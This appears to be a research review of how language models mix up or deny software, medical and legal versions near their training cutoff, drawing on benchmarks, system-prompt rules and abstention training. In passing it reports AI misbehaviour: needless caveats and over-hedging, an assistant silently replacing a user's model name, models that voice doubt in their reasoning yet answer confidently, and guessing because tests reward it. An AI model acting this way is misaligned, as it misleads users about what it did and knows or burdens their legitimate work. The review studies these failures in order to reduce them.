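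For GPT-5.4, S averages 92.0 and E averages 86.4, so B is 2 × 92.0 × 86.4 / 178.4, or 89.1. The standard deviation of E is about 4.0 points and the anachronistic rate is about 2.0%. Subtracting half of each (2.0 and 1.0 points) from B gives 86.1. The published score is 86.0 because it averages scores calculated separately for each library and task. GPT-5.5 has almost the same averages, but its knowledge is less even across versions, which lowers its score by 2.7 points and puts it second with 85.1. Halving the penalties is arbitrary, but other weights barely changed the ranking.

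### Lower scores on newer versions

Scores on stable functions were about the same for every version, but scores on evolving functions were lower for newer versions. On PyTorch, the gap grew from 7.5 points at the oldest version to 24.8 at the newest for GPT-5.1, and from 5.6 to 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Reasoning raised the scores, but the gap still grew by about as much. Scores for the three sizes of Qwen3.5 fell in parallel, with the larger models scoring higher at every version. The same decline appeared in three more libraries.

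The timing of training cutoffs only partly explains the growing gap, even though the newest versions came out close to the models' cutoffs or after them. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all show the gap, and their stated cutoffs are later than every version in the test. For models whose cutoffs fall between tested versions, scores on evolving functions dropped by 4.8 points across the versions before the cutoff and by another 8.3 points after it, so the decline begins well before the cutoff.

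Cipollone and colleagues conclude that the decline depends on how much code people had written for each version by the time of training. This fits other kinds of training text, which also cover recent months thinly. They also argue that if closeness to the cutoff were the cause, scores on stable functions would have fallen too. This argument is weaker, because stable functions also appear in years of older training code.

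### Naming the version

Telling a model which version to use brought no measurable gain overall. In the function-calling task, the researchers first showed a model only the code, then added a description of the missing function, and then the version number. The description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. On PyTorch's evolving functions, the version number raised accuracy by 1.2 points for GPT-5.1 and 1.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, and lowered it by 0.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

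The description probably helped mainly by telling the model which function the programmer wanted. It came from the official documentation, but the researchers had removed the function's name and any mention of versions, so the gain does not prove that documentation prevents version mix-ups.

The result for the version number is also limited because this task scores only the function's name. Models rarely take a name from the wrong version, so there were few errors for including the version number to prevent. When models listed parameters, about 4% to 14% of the parameters came from a different version, even though the question always specified the version. Specifying it therefore doesn't prevent all mix-ups, but we can't tell how many it does prevent without a comparison that leaves it out.

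A newer test that runs the code suggests a small benefit. In *Beyond Repository Boundaries*, Le-Anh, Hai and colleagues (2026) gave three open models 316 programming tasks and ran the solutions with an older and a newer set of libraries. Naming the library and version changed the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by −0.7 to +3.8 percentage points, and supplying official documentation changed it by −1.0 to +4.1. With the older libraries, a system that retrieves relevant parts of the installed library's source code gained 4.7 to 6.3 points.

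Without help, the models solved 25% to 32% of these tasks with the older libraries and 35% to 41% with the newer ones, whereas in LibEvoBench newer versions were harder. The results may be compatible, because if a model writes code for the versions it has seen most, it will do worse on both older and newer ones.

### Errors that give no warning

Cipollone and colleagues argue that version errors rarely prompt a model to consult the documentation, even when it can. A model that hasn't learned about a change uses a familiar function that exists in most versions. The code runs and passes automatic checks, so neither the model nor the programmer has a reason to look anything up.

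In one test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a web search tool for all 16,444 PyTorch function-calling tasks, each of which named the exact version, but it never used the tool. The instruction to output only the missing code may have contributed. An assistant in a longer conversation might search more often.

*RustEvo^2* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of code that works but is out of date. Version 1.77.0 of the Rust programming language, released in March 2024, added a safe way to get the first few elements of a list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which has an April 2024 cutoff, instead wrote an older solution that bypasses some of Rust's protections against memory errors. When the researchers told the model about the new function, it used the function correctly.

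Other version errors do give a warning. A program that passes a parameter the installed version doesn't accept usually stops with an error message, and models make good use of these messages. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, Misra and colleagues showed models the error from a failed test and let them try again. Gemini 2.0 Flash's success rate on a separate set of hidden tests rose from 44.2% to 70.4%, and GPT-4.1's from 48.5% to 63.4%.

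### Success rates when the code has to run

Misra and colleagues wrote their 328 problems by hand, each about a documented change in one of 26 Python libraries. Each problem names a version released between 2014 and 2023, and the researchers ran the solutions with that version installed. They chose versions that most of the models had probably seen in training, so that the hard part would be telling versions apart.

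In July 2025, the best models solved about half of the problems without help, led by OpenAI's o1 with 51.2%. Retrieving documentation raised GPT-4.1's score from 48.5% to 58.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest with retrieval, at 59.4%. The search found only about half of the relevant documents, so better retrieval might have helped more. Some of the failures are probably ordinary programming mistakes, so these scores don't measure how often models make anachronistic errors.

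Liang and colleagues studied versions of the programming language Rust released before and after the cutoff. Rust is useful for this because a new version comes out about every six weeks. They collected 588 changes to Rust's standard library and 15 popular packages, mostly from July 2023 to January 2025, and had an AI model write a programming task for each. The task doesn't name the new or changed function, but the solution has to use it.

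In one comparison, five models with cutoffs from October 2023 to July 2024 solved 56.1% of 204 tasks about changes from before all their cutoffs, and 32.5% of 220 tasks about changes from after them. Even for the later changes, a model can sometimes guess a function from its resemblance to others.

The later tasks may also have been harder. When the researchers supplied information about the correct function, the models solved 70.9% of the earlier tasks but only 41.4% of the later ones, so the gap grew. Liang and colleagues suggest that models use such information less well for functions they never saw in training. The two groups contain different tasks, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

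In another comparison, with a partly different set of models, retrieval raised the success rate on changes made after the cutoff from 34.9% to 48.4%. For DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, retrieval worked about as well as supplying the correct information directly. Liang and colleagues estimate that retrieval closes about 60% of the gap between no information and complete information. But their scores for complete information are the same as those for all 588 tasks, old and new, so that estimate isn't reliable.

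The type of change matters too, but the two studies found opposite patterns. Even with information supplied, models in the Rust study solved 38.0% of tasks in which a function's behavior had changed but its name and parameters had not, compared with 65.8% for newly added functions. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, changes in behavior were the easiest and new features were the hardest.

All the models in these two studies are well out of date. LibEvoBench gives some idea of the progress since, because it includes both GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. GPT-4.1 scored 62.2 on recalling the parameters of PyTorch's evolving functions, and GPT-5.5 scored 86.1. The gap between evolving and stable functions on that task shrank from 24.6 points to 9.6. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2, which probably does better.

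### Outdated medical advice

Medical advice also comes in versions. Cochrane, an organization that reviews medical evidence, updates its conclusions as new studies appear. In 2011 it found too little good evidence to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. In 2019 it concluded that they may help a little.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, turned 16,501 Cochrane reviews into questions about whether the evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. For 512 questions, the correct answer had changed. Eight models gave the outdated answer to 32% to 41% of these, but guessing at random among the three answers would give it about 33% of the time. Six models matched the outdated answers slightly better than the latest ones, while Llama 3.3 and OLMo 2 did the reverse. All eight scored so low on both that these results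 are weak evidence of outdated knowledge.

The pattern is clearer across the full set of questions. Average scores were lower for every year after 2016 than for any year before it, even though the models' training data ran until 2023. The researchers also searched OLMo 2's training data for the reviews' titles and found older titles more often, just as older versions of a library appear in more code.

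Tests on clinical guidelines provide stronger evidence of mix-ups. For *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), Guan, Jin and colleagues created 721 multiple-choice questions about points that changed between versions of a medical society's guideline. Each question names the guideline's year and offers the current recommendation, the outdated one, two plausible wrong answers and "I don't know".

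GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time, the outdated one 15.1%, and the two other wrong answers 2.9% combined. Most of its errors were therefore recommendations from an earlier version. It chose the outdated recommendation about five times as often as the other two wrong answers combined, whereas random guessing among the three would have chosen it half as often.

The researchers then changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the outdated answer correct. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its previous level, depending on the model. In the best case, medical search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on these questions from 37.7% to 51.9%. For other combinations of model, tools and questions, accuracy changed by only −3.2 to +5.9 points. In one failure, the model found the right guideline along with other documents that may have contradicted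 it.

So models were more accurate on current guidelines than on the guidelines these replaced, perhaps because later articles repeat the current advice and rarely describe the old. But among current guidelines, accuracy was gradually lower for newer ones, with no sharp drop at the cutoff. Both the coding and the medical results suggest that a model tends to give the version it has learned best, which may be older or newer than the one in the question.

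Guan and colleagues also asked models whether a recommendation was valid in each year from 2000 to 2026. A model that keeps versions apart should accept the old recommendation until the guideline changed and the new one from then on. GPT-5 did this for 3.6% of the cases and GPT-4.1 for 1.8%, while three smaller models never did. Judging from these percentages, the sample was probably only about 55 cases. The test is also demanding, because each case requires 54 consistent answers.

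### Amended laws

None of these studies covers law, so any conclusion about amended laws is a prediction from code and medicine. A model trained in 2027, for example, could mix up versions of the EU's AI Act because its training data will probably contain both the original and the postponed date for the Annex III rules on high-risk systems, under the same law number.

Such a model might give the old date to an employer who asks about the amended Act, or the new date to a historian who asks what the original Act required. Questions about earlier versions are common in law, because courts often apply the rules that were in force when the events happened. People also ask about earlier versions of standards, for example at companies still certified under ISO 9001:2015.

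## What a model should conclude and say about a version it does not know

A model that mixes up two versions has at least learned something about both. If a version came out after the training cutoff, the model has learned little or nothing about it and usually has to answer anyway. It can work toward a sensible answer in five steps:

1. Establish today's date.
2. Work out the deployment gap, bearing in mind that knowledge of the last months before the cutoff is thin too.
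3. Estimate the chance that the developer released a successor during the gap.
4. Judge the successor's name and its contents separately, since a developer can break a naming pattern while changing little else.
5. Decide what to say or do according to what a mistake would cost.

The system prompts that give Claude the date apply only to its website and phone apps. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, they don't apply to the API, through which programmers connect Claude to their own software. A coding assistant that uses the API may therefore not have the date unless its developer supplies it. A date given at the start of a conversation can also become outdated during a long task. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists an experimental setting, added on October 30, 2026, that periodically gives an agent the current time, but the setting is off by default.

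Without a date, a model should assume that a good deal of time has passed since its training cutoff, and a year is a reasonable guess. A model that treats the end of its training data as the present is in effect assuming that no time has passed, which is always wrong. Haiku 4.5 was more than a year past its cutoff while it was still the newest Haiku. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示* (2024), the Chinese page with an older model's system prompts, has an entry from May 29, 2026, 33 months after that model's cutoff.

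### The chance that a successor exists

Suppose a developer releases new versions at irregular intervals, at an average rate r. The chance of at least one release in a period t is:

1 − e^(−rt)

The constant e is about 2.718. The formula assumes that a release is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one was. The numbers that follow are only illustrative.

With a deployment gap of five months, a series with a new version every two months on average has an r of 0.5 per month and an rt of 2.5, so the chance of at least one successor is 1 − e^(−2.5), or about 92%. For a series with a new version every two years, rt is 5/24, or about 0.21, and the chance is about 19%.

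The chance that a model names a successor correctly is the chance that one exists multiplied by the chance that the model guesses its name. If it guesses the name correctly half the time, its guess matches a real version 46% of the time in the faster series (0.92 × 0.5) and about 9% of the time in the slower series.

The guess is even less likely to be the latest version. In the faster series, the chance of exactly one release in five months is 21% (2.5 × e^(−2.5)), and the chance of two or more is 71%. The next name in the series is the latest only if there was exactly one release and it took that name, which happens about 10% of the time. So the model can be about 92% sure that its knowledge is out of date and about 90% sure that the next name in the series is not the latest.

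The result depends heavily on which releases the model counts. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra on July 9, 2026. Sol had two successors by the end of September, GPT-6 Sol on September 22 and GPT-6.1 Sol a week later. A later edition of OpenAI's *Changelog* shows a version of GPT-6.2 Sol in use by November 24. Terra had only one successor listed in that time, GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26. A model that counted every GPT release would greatly overestimate how often OpenAI releases a new Terra.

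A model that is unsure how often new versions are released should be less sure that a successor exists. If releases every month and every six months seem equally likely, the chance of a successor after five months is the average of 99% and 57%, which is 78%. Using the average of the two rates in the formula would give 95%.

### Releases on a schedule

The formula fails for developers who release on a schedule. With one release a year on average, it gives a 22% chance of a successor after three months and 34% after five. But Python 3.15 was due on October 1, 2026, so for an assistant with an end-of-June cutoff, the chance that it was out was close to zero on September 30 and close to 100% by December 5.

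For scheduled releases, a model should compare today's date with the planned release date and allow for delays like those to Python 3.15 and Ubuntu 6.06. On October 3, it should have said that Python 3.15 was due two days earlier and might be out, and in December, that 3.15 was almost certainly out. The schedule also gives the version's name, so the model doesn't have to lower its confidence in case it guessed the name wrong.

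Some series fall between the two cases, and the chance of a successor depends on how old the latest known version is. For example, ISO published new editions of its quality management standard six to eight years apart until 2015, so another edition one year after the last would have been far less likely than the formula implies.

### What an unfamiliar name is evidence of

When a user supplies the name, the model doesn't have to guess it, but it may be tempted to treat its own ignorance as a sign that the version isn't real. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when that is justified. Let p be the chance that the name is real, judged before the model considers whether it recognizes it. Let u be the chance that the model would fail to recognize the name if it were real. A made-up name is almost always unfamiliar, so for simplicity assume it always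 is. Then:

chance that an unfamiliar name is real = pu / (pu + 1 − p)

If the version came out after the cutoff, the model could hardly have learned about it, so u is 1. The formula then reduces to p, so the model's confidence should not change. The table shows other cases. It sets p at 90% because people who name a version in a work request have usually seen it somewhere. The values of u are again illustrative.

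| When the version would have come out | u | Chance that it is real |
|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 1 | 90% |
| In the last month before the cutoff | 0.7 | 86% |
| Two years before the cutoff, little known | 0.5 | 82% |
| Four years before the cutoff, very popular | 0.01 | 8% |

The name often shows which row applies. Claude Fable 5.2 must be newer than Fable 5, so a model with an end-of-June cutoff may have seen little or nothing about it. But Windows 9 would have come out between two versions that every current model knows well, so a model that has never read about its release can be fairly sure there wasn't one.

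Even for a version from after the cutoff, unfamiliarity can be slight evidence that it isn't real, because some versions, such as ISO 9001:2026 and Python 3.15, appear in public documents long before their release. If nine in ten versions of some kind leave such traces, the chance u that a real one is unfamiliar is 0.1, and not recognizing a name lowers the probability that it is real from 90% to 47%. AI companies often announce a model on the day they release it, so not recognizing Fable 5.2 is very weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

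### What Anthropic instructs Claude to do

Anthropic has changed its instructions on this subject several times. In the July 2024 prompt for Claude Opus 3, Anthropic told the model to answer as "a highly informed individual in August 2023" would when talking to someone from the current date. This helps, because such a person would know that time had passed. But the prompt doesn't specify how that person should respond to an unfamiliar model name, so they might say either that the model must be new or that it doesn't exist.

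Under a more precise rule in the same prompt, Claude should warn that it may be hallucinating when it gives detailed information about something so obscure that the internet probably mentions it only once or twice, and leave the warning out when the information probably appears many times. This rule fits how models learn, and it suggests that a model should give the same warning about versions released just before its cutoff, which may be famous by the time a user asks but were still rarely mentioned in the training data.

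Anthropic later used the system prompt to correct one false denial. Willison (2026) explains in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* that the Opus 4.6 prompt stated that Donald Trump was the current US president and had been inaugurated on January 20, 2025. Without that sentence, the model would deny it. Willison attributes the denial to the model's cutoff combined with its knowledge that Trump had falsely claimed to win the 2020 election. But Anthropic says Opus 4.6's training data ends in August 2025, seven months after the inauguration. The model apparently rejected a true claim because it resembled a false one it had learned about more thoroughly. Anthropic removed the sentence for Opus 4.7, which has a later cutoff.

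In the prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, 2026, Anthropic tells the model that it "neither confirms nor denies" claims about the time after June 2026 that it can't verify without search. For current news, the model should give the latest information from before its cutoff, note that this may be outdated, and suggest a web search. Anthropic also tells Claude to say so when it can't verify an identifier, figure or name, and to say that it doesn't know instead of guessing when it has no real basis for one. This instruction applies directly to version numbers.

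Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026) keeps the main rule in a prompt dated November 9, with the cutoff changed to May 2026. That prompt doesn't include the sentence about unverified identifiers and names. The sentence would be useful there too, because Opus 5 is just as likely to be asked about software released after its cutoff.

The rule prevents false denials if the model follows it, but the model must first recognize that a claim concerns the time after its cutoff, and an unfamiliar name doesn't show when the version was released. The rule also draws a sharp line at the end of a month, although the model's knowledge fades over the several months before it. A model could therefore follow the rule and still deny the existence of a version released two weeks before its cutoff.

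Taken literally, "neither confirms nor denies" would also keep a model from saying how likely it is that a version exists. A well-informed person who had been away for five months and was asked whether there was a new Claude model would say that there very probably was, not just "I can't know."

Anthropic also tells its models about some later events, including the suspension of Fable 5 in June. In the Opus 5 prompt, it warns that things may have changed since that notice and tells the model to search for newer information if possible. The prompt also lists the newest Claude models with their exact identifiers, which is more useful to programmers. The list included Fable 5.1 on October 30, and Anthropic replaced it with Fable 5.2 on November 9, the day the new model launched. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* also includes the new names and describes Opus 4.7 as belonging to an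 earlier generation.

These lists cover only Anthropic's own products, and other parts of a prompt can become outdated. In November, the Opus 5 prompt still called a way of redirecting some requests "very recent", although Anthropic had introduced it with Fable 5 in June. The published prompts are also incomplete. *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics* (Willison, 2026) includes Fable 5.1's description of extra instructions that Anthropic adds for particular tools, including web search. So Anthropic may give its models unpublished guidance on unfamiliar versions.

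### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public description of how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI updated it on August 18, 2026, to clarify how models should handle "false or unsupported premises" and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

A question about a version can rest on a false premise or an unsupported one. If a user asks about new features in Python 3.26, a model that learned about the Steering Council's vote can reply that there is no such version. If a user asks about Claude Fable 5.2, a model with a June 2026 cutoff has no evidence either way about whether it exists. Models wrongly deny that a version exists when they treat an unsupported premise as a false one.

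OpenAI revised the Spec again on October 29. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, it explains that it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation. Honesty is part of one of the new text's five core values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. By that standard, a model should distinguish the price it learned for Fable 5 from the price it assumes for Fable 5.2.

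In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the October text with the previous version and found them similar in substance. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

Two passages he quotes on other topics would also help with versions. In one, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. An assistant does this when it changes `claude-fable-5-2` to `claude-fable-5` without mentioning it. In the other, OpenAI requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real even if a task looks like a simulation. This would limit the damage if an agent mistook a genuine document from 2026 for fiction.

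Models may not follow a published rule. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as partly a target for future behavior. When OpenAI tested its models against the whole Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%. Those scores combine many kinds of behavior, so a model could do well overall and still handle unfamiliar versions badly.

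### An unfamiliar model name in code

The assistant from the earlier example has an end-of-June cutoff and no search tool. On December 5, 2026, a programmer asks it for a script that calls `claude-fable-5-2`. The name is probably real, because five months have passed since the cutoff, Anthropic releases models often, and the name fits the pattern of earlier ones. The assistant's not recognizing the name is almost no evidence against it.

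Anthropic's rule doesn't settle what to do next, because the assistant has to put some model name in the script. It can keep the model name the user gave and act as though that model exists, or substitute an older one and act as though it doesn't. If it keeps a wrong name, Anthropic's servers return an error the first time the user runs the script. But if it replaces a correct name, the script runs with the wrong model, perhaps for weeks.

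Suppose a programmer loses two minutes if the assistant keeps a model name that turns out not to exist, and an hour if it replaces a real one unnoticed. Keeping the name is then better if the chance that it is real is above about 3% (2 divided by 62). The assistant should therefore keep even a name it doubts, such as `claude-haiku-5`, and mention the doubt. It should also mention an apparent typo instead of silently correcting it.

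The assistant knows less about the settings. Any optional setting it remembers from Fable 5 could have changed, so it should write the simplest call that does the job and leave those settings out. One sentence of explanation is enough: "I don't have information about Fable 5.2, so this follows the format for Fable 5, and I'd check the release notes before adding other settings."

An unfamiliar *package* name calls for more caution, because installing a slopsquatter's code by mistake can do much more harm than losing two minutes. An agent that can't verify the package should ask before installing it, even if the name is very likely real.

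### A false claim about a new law

Suppose an employer writes in December 2026 that in September the EU repealed the AI Act's rules for hiring software, and asks for help removing the company's compliance checks. The claim is false, because the EU only postponed those rules to December 2027.

An assistant with a June cutoff can't check what happened in September. But the EU normally takes many months to repeal part of a law, with a public proposal and votes in the Parliament and the Council, so a September repeal would probably have left traces before the end of June. If the assistant saw none, but had a 10% chance of missing them, Bayes' rule lowers the probability that the employer's claim is true from 50% to about 9%.

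The assistant can therefore say that, as of June 2026, it knows of no proposal to repeal the rules, and that the Council approved a postponement on June 29, which may be what the employer has in mind. It should recommend keeping the checks until somebody has read the current text on EUR-Lex. Waiting a day would do little harm, but removing the checks because of a misremembered headline could put the company in breach of the law when the rules begin to apply.

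If the employer had instead written that the rules were postponed to December 2027, the assistant would have had good reason to believe it, because the final approval came just before the cutoff. Both claims concern the same rules and the same months, and both would surprise someone who knew only the original Act. The assistant can judge which one to believe only from what it learned about the legislative process.

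A model can easily misuse this reasoning. Opus 4.6 presumably had plenty of evidence that Trump's claim about the 2020 election was false, but none of it had any bearing on the 2024 election. A model should doubt a claim when the event would have left earlier traces that the model hasn't seen. A claim's resemblance to an old falsehood is not enough reason to doubt it.

### A request for "the latest" without search

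An assistant should check whether it can look something up before telling a user that it can't. In the Opus 4.7 prompt that Willison describes, Anthropic instructs Claude to check for an available tool before concluding that it lacks a capability, and to use tools before asking the user to do the work.

If an assistant with a June cutoff really has no search, it could answer a question about the latest Claude Opus like this: "The newest I know of is Opus 4.8, as of June 2026. There is probably a newer one by now, and Anthropic's models page lists it." The correct answer in December is Opus 5.5, two releases later. If the assistant had guessed the next name, it might have said Opus 5, which is real but also outdated.

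A request for code that uses the latest model is harder, because code needs a definite name. Some developers offer an alias, a fixed name that they point to different versions over time. For example, OpenAI's `chat-latest` refers to the latest model in ChatGPT, and the company moved it to newer models in August, October and November 2026. An assistant that knows the alias can write working code without knowing the current version's name. But the program's behavior may change without notice, and OpenAI recommends the GPT-6.2 family instead for software in regular use.

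If there is no suitable alias, the assistant can use the newest version it knows, put its name in one clearly marked place, and tell the user to update it. The script will probably run unless the developer has retired that version, while a guessed identifier would probably fail.

### The case against constant caveats

Almost any fact might have changed since the cutoff, so a model could attach a warning to nearly every answer. In one paragraph of the Fable 5.1 prompt, Anthropic tells the model to say so wherever its knowledge "could be superseded," but also to mention the cutoff only when relevant.

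Users dislike unnecessary warnings. On March 3, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.3 Instant to reduce needless caveats and dead ends, citing user feedback. Anthropic asks its recent models to keep caveats brief and spend most of the response on the main answer. In the Opus 5 prompt, it also tells Claude to avoid the phrase "honest caveat". We can't tell from these changes whether the warnings ever prevented mistakes.

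A warning is worth including when it saves readers more time, on average, than it takes to read. Suppose it takes five seconds to read, the mistake it might prevent would waste an hour, and one reader in twenty acts on it. Leaving aside the time needed to check, the warning saves time overall if the chance of a mistake is above about 3%. By this rough estimate, a warning is justified for the price of a recent AI model, but not for how a function in Python 3.8 behaves. Repeating the warning on every answer makes it less useful where it is needed, because fewer readers act on it. If only one in two hundred does, the threshold rises to about 28%.

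Too much caution can also hide what a model knows. GPT-5 often said it didn't know financial facts that it could pick out of a list. And when a model hedges every statement, users can't tell which ones are doubtful.

Including a date in the claim usually works better than adding a general disclaimer. If a model says "Claude Opus 4.8 is the newest Opus, but my information may be out of date", the reader has to work out how old the information is. "Claude Opus 4.8 was the newest Opus in June 2026" is shorter and remains true after the next release.

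## Training models to allow for what they have missed

A developer can put a rule about unfamiliar versions in a system prompt, but the rule reaches only the products that use that prompt. Training could build the same behavior into the model itself. *Temporal humility* is a trained habit of allowing for unseen changes since the cutoff, without denying them or making them up. Developers would have to train several things to produce it, each in its own way:

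| What training could change | How |
|---|---|
| The model's estimate of the date | Train on text labeled with its date and on conversations that state today's date |
| Its willingness to say it doesn't know | Score "I don't know" above a wrong answer |
| Its knowledge of particular new versions | Train further on documents about them |
| Its response to unfamiliar names | Train on names it can't have learned, some real and some made up |

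Improving one of these abilities doesn't guarantee improvement in the others. A model that correctly gives the date as December 2026 may still make up a version number, and a model that can describe Claude Fable 5.2 in detail may still deny that Fable 5.2 has a successor.

### Training on dated text

Telling a model when each piece of training text was written can help it distinguish what was true in different years. *A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (2025) describes a simple method that Dhingra and colleagues published in 2022. They hid words in a text and trained a model to restore them using the text's date, so the model could learn that the correct ending of a sentence may depend on the year.

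Other researchers separate training data by date. *TiMoE* (2025) trains "expert" models on different periods and uses the date of a question to choose among them. It reports better results on changing facts than ordinary models of similar size achieve. *DatedGPT* (2026) presents a series of small models whose training data ends in successive years, each with instruction training suited to its cutoff. This is meant to keep later information out, so that a model can't use knowledge of an outcome when it forecasts.

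Training on dated text may help a model connect numpy 1.24 with 2023, which should reduce anachronistic errors. But none of that text is dated after the cutoff, so a model can't learn from it what came out later. Early work by Zhao and colleagues had the same limit, since their extra training only brought out what Llama 2 had already learned.

Changing which year a model treats as the present takes a different kind of training example. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that even these examples can correct the year a model states while barely changing the verb tenses it uses.

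### Why tests reward guessing

Even a model with the right date may learn to guess if its developer trains and selects models by their test scores. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students in an exam. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess can only help. Of the ten widely used tests they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth may give some. They argue that adding a separate test for made-up answers won't change much as long as the main tests still reward guessing.

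"Why Language Models Hallucinate" also explains why these errors arise. For facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a model's error rate after its main training should be at least about the share of those facts that appeared only once in its data. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of them wrong. Version numbers are more regular than birthdays, but a release from the last weeks before the cutoff may well appear only once.

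Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold, t, in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's chance of being right is p, its average score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero only when p is greater than t. The deduction is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper misprints this as 2) and 9 points for 90%.

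Take the illustrative series from earlier, with a new version every two months on average and a deployment gap of five months. These are the average scores for three claims a model might make about it:

| Claim | Chance that it is right | No deduction | t = 50% | t = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A successor exists | 92% | +0.92 | +0.84 | +0.20 |
| The next name in the series exists | 46% | +0.46 | −0.08 | −4.40 |
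| The next name is the latest version | 10% | +0.10 | −0.80 | −8.00 |

If wrong answers lose no points, a model asked for the latest version should guess the next name, even though it will be wrong nine times out of ten. With either deduction, it should say that there is probably a successor and leave out the name. Kalai and colleagues want models to give the most useful response that meets the threshold, which can be a less specific answer. But they acknowledge that grading answers only as correct, incorrect or "I don't know" is too crude. A grader limited to those categories might give no credit for "there is probably a newer Opus than 4.8".

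The rule also depends on the model's estimate of p. A model that assumes no time has passed since its cutoff may be 99% sure that Opus 4.8 is the latest, and no reasonable threshold would stop it from saying so.

### What abstention training gains and loses

Researchers call holding back from a definite answer *abstention*. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. It counted caveats and partial answers as abstention, so "the newest I know of is Opus 4.8" would probably have qualified. Larger models did hardly any better than smaller ones.

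They also compared two models trained to reason at length with the ordinary models they were built from. The reasoning training reduced abstention by 24% on average, even on mathematics and science questions. The models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but then gave a definite answer. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding only correct answers caused this, which would fit the incentive argument. On one set of questions, whose answers had changed since the models' cutoffs, the more accurate models tended to abstain less. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not hold for current ones.

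Changing the reward can reverse the effect. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. It compared this with a reward that treated abstaining as wrong, and with R-Tuning, an older method that trains a model to reply "I don't know" to questions it got wrong in all 256 attempts. The results are averages over four sets of factual questions, answered without retrieval. The models declined to answer the questions they got neither right nor wrong.

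| Training | Llama 3.1 8B, correct | Llama 3.1 8B, wrong | Qwen2.5 7B, correct | Qwen2.5 7B, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.1% | 53.1% | 22.7% | 61.4% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 9.8% | 11.3% |
| Abstaining scored as wrong | 36.7% | 63.3% | 28.6% | 70.6% |
| Abstaining scored as 0 | 31.0% | 20.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% |

Scoring abstention as 0 removed most of the wrong answers. It also lowered the share of correct answers by about one percentage point for Llama and about four for Qwen. Compared with scoring abstention as wrong, the drop was about six points for Llama and ten for Qwen. A developer who ranked the models by correct answers alone would therefore pick the one that guesses. The loss was also uneven. On the hardest set of questions, Qwen declined 91% of the time, and its share of correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

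A model trained to abstain on one kind of question may not abstain on another. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on questions about who held a role or was married to whom at a given time, then tested it on an unrelated set of reading questions. Before the training, the model declined 1,266 of the 1,531 unanswerable questions, but also 1,047 that it should have answered. Afterward, it declined only 11 of the unanswerable questions and 4 of the answerable ones. The reward didn't penalize wrong answers, which may be why the model almost stopped declining. A developer who wants a model to abstain on questions about version numbers should probably include such questions in the training.

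### Teaching a model the new versions

A developer could also reduce the number of versions a model has missed by training it further on release notes and new documentation. Code models may also need training to stop calling outdated functions. *Towards Knowledge Alignment in Code LLMs* (2026) collected 9,087 samples of real code that call outdated functions and 18,340 that call their replacements, then used contrasting examples to steer four code models toward the new calls. This helps programmers who want the current version, but a model that has unlearned the old calls may fail programmers whose projects still depend on them.

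Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, tested how well models absorb new facts. To make sure the facts were new, they invented events for the years 2030 to 2035, including typhoons, elections and a World Cup. An AI model wrote news articles about the events, along with questions that each had a preferred answer and worse ones that were outdated, made up or needlessly evasive.

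After training on 542 of these facts, three small models answered 65% to 79% of the questions correctly. They had trouble with exact numbers. In 64% of the cases where a model did better with the facts in its prompt than after training, the question involved a number, such as a typhoon's wind speed. Version identifiers may well cause the same trouble, since one wrong digit makes them useless.

Such training can also make a model forget facts that have not changed. In a second experiment, Zheng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 altered facts. When asked for unchanged facts about the same or similar subjects, it was right only 10% of the time, compared with 54% without the training. Adding examples of unchanged facts to the training brought this to 52%. A developer who trains a model on the changes in Fable 5.2 should therefore also include what stayed the same.

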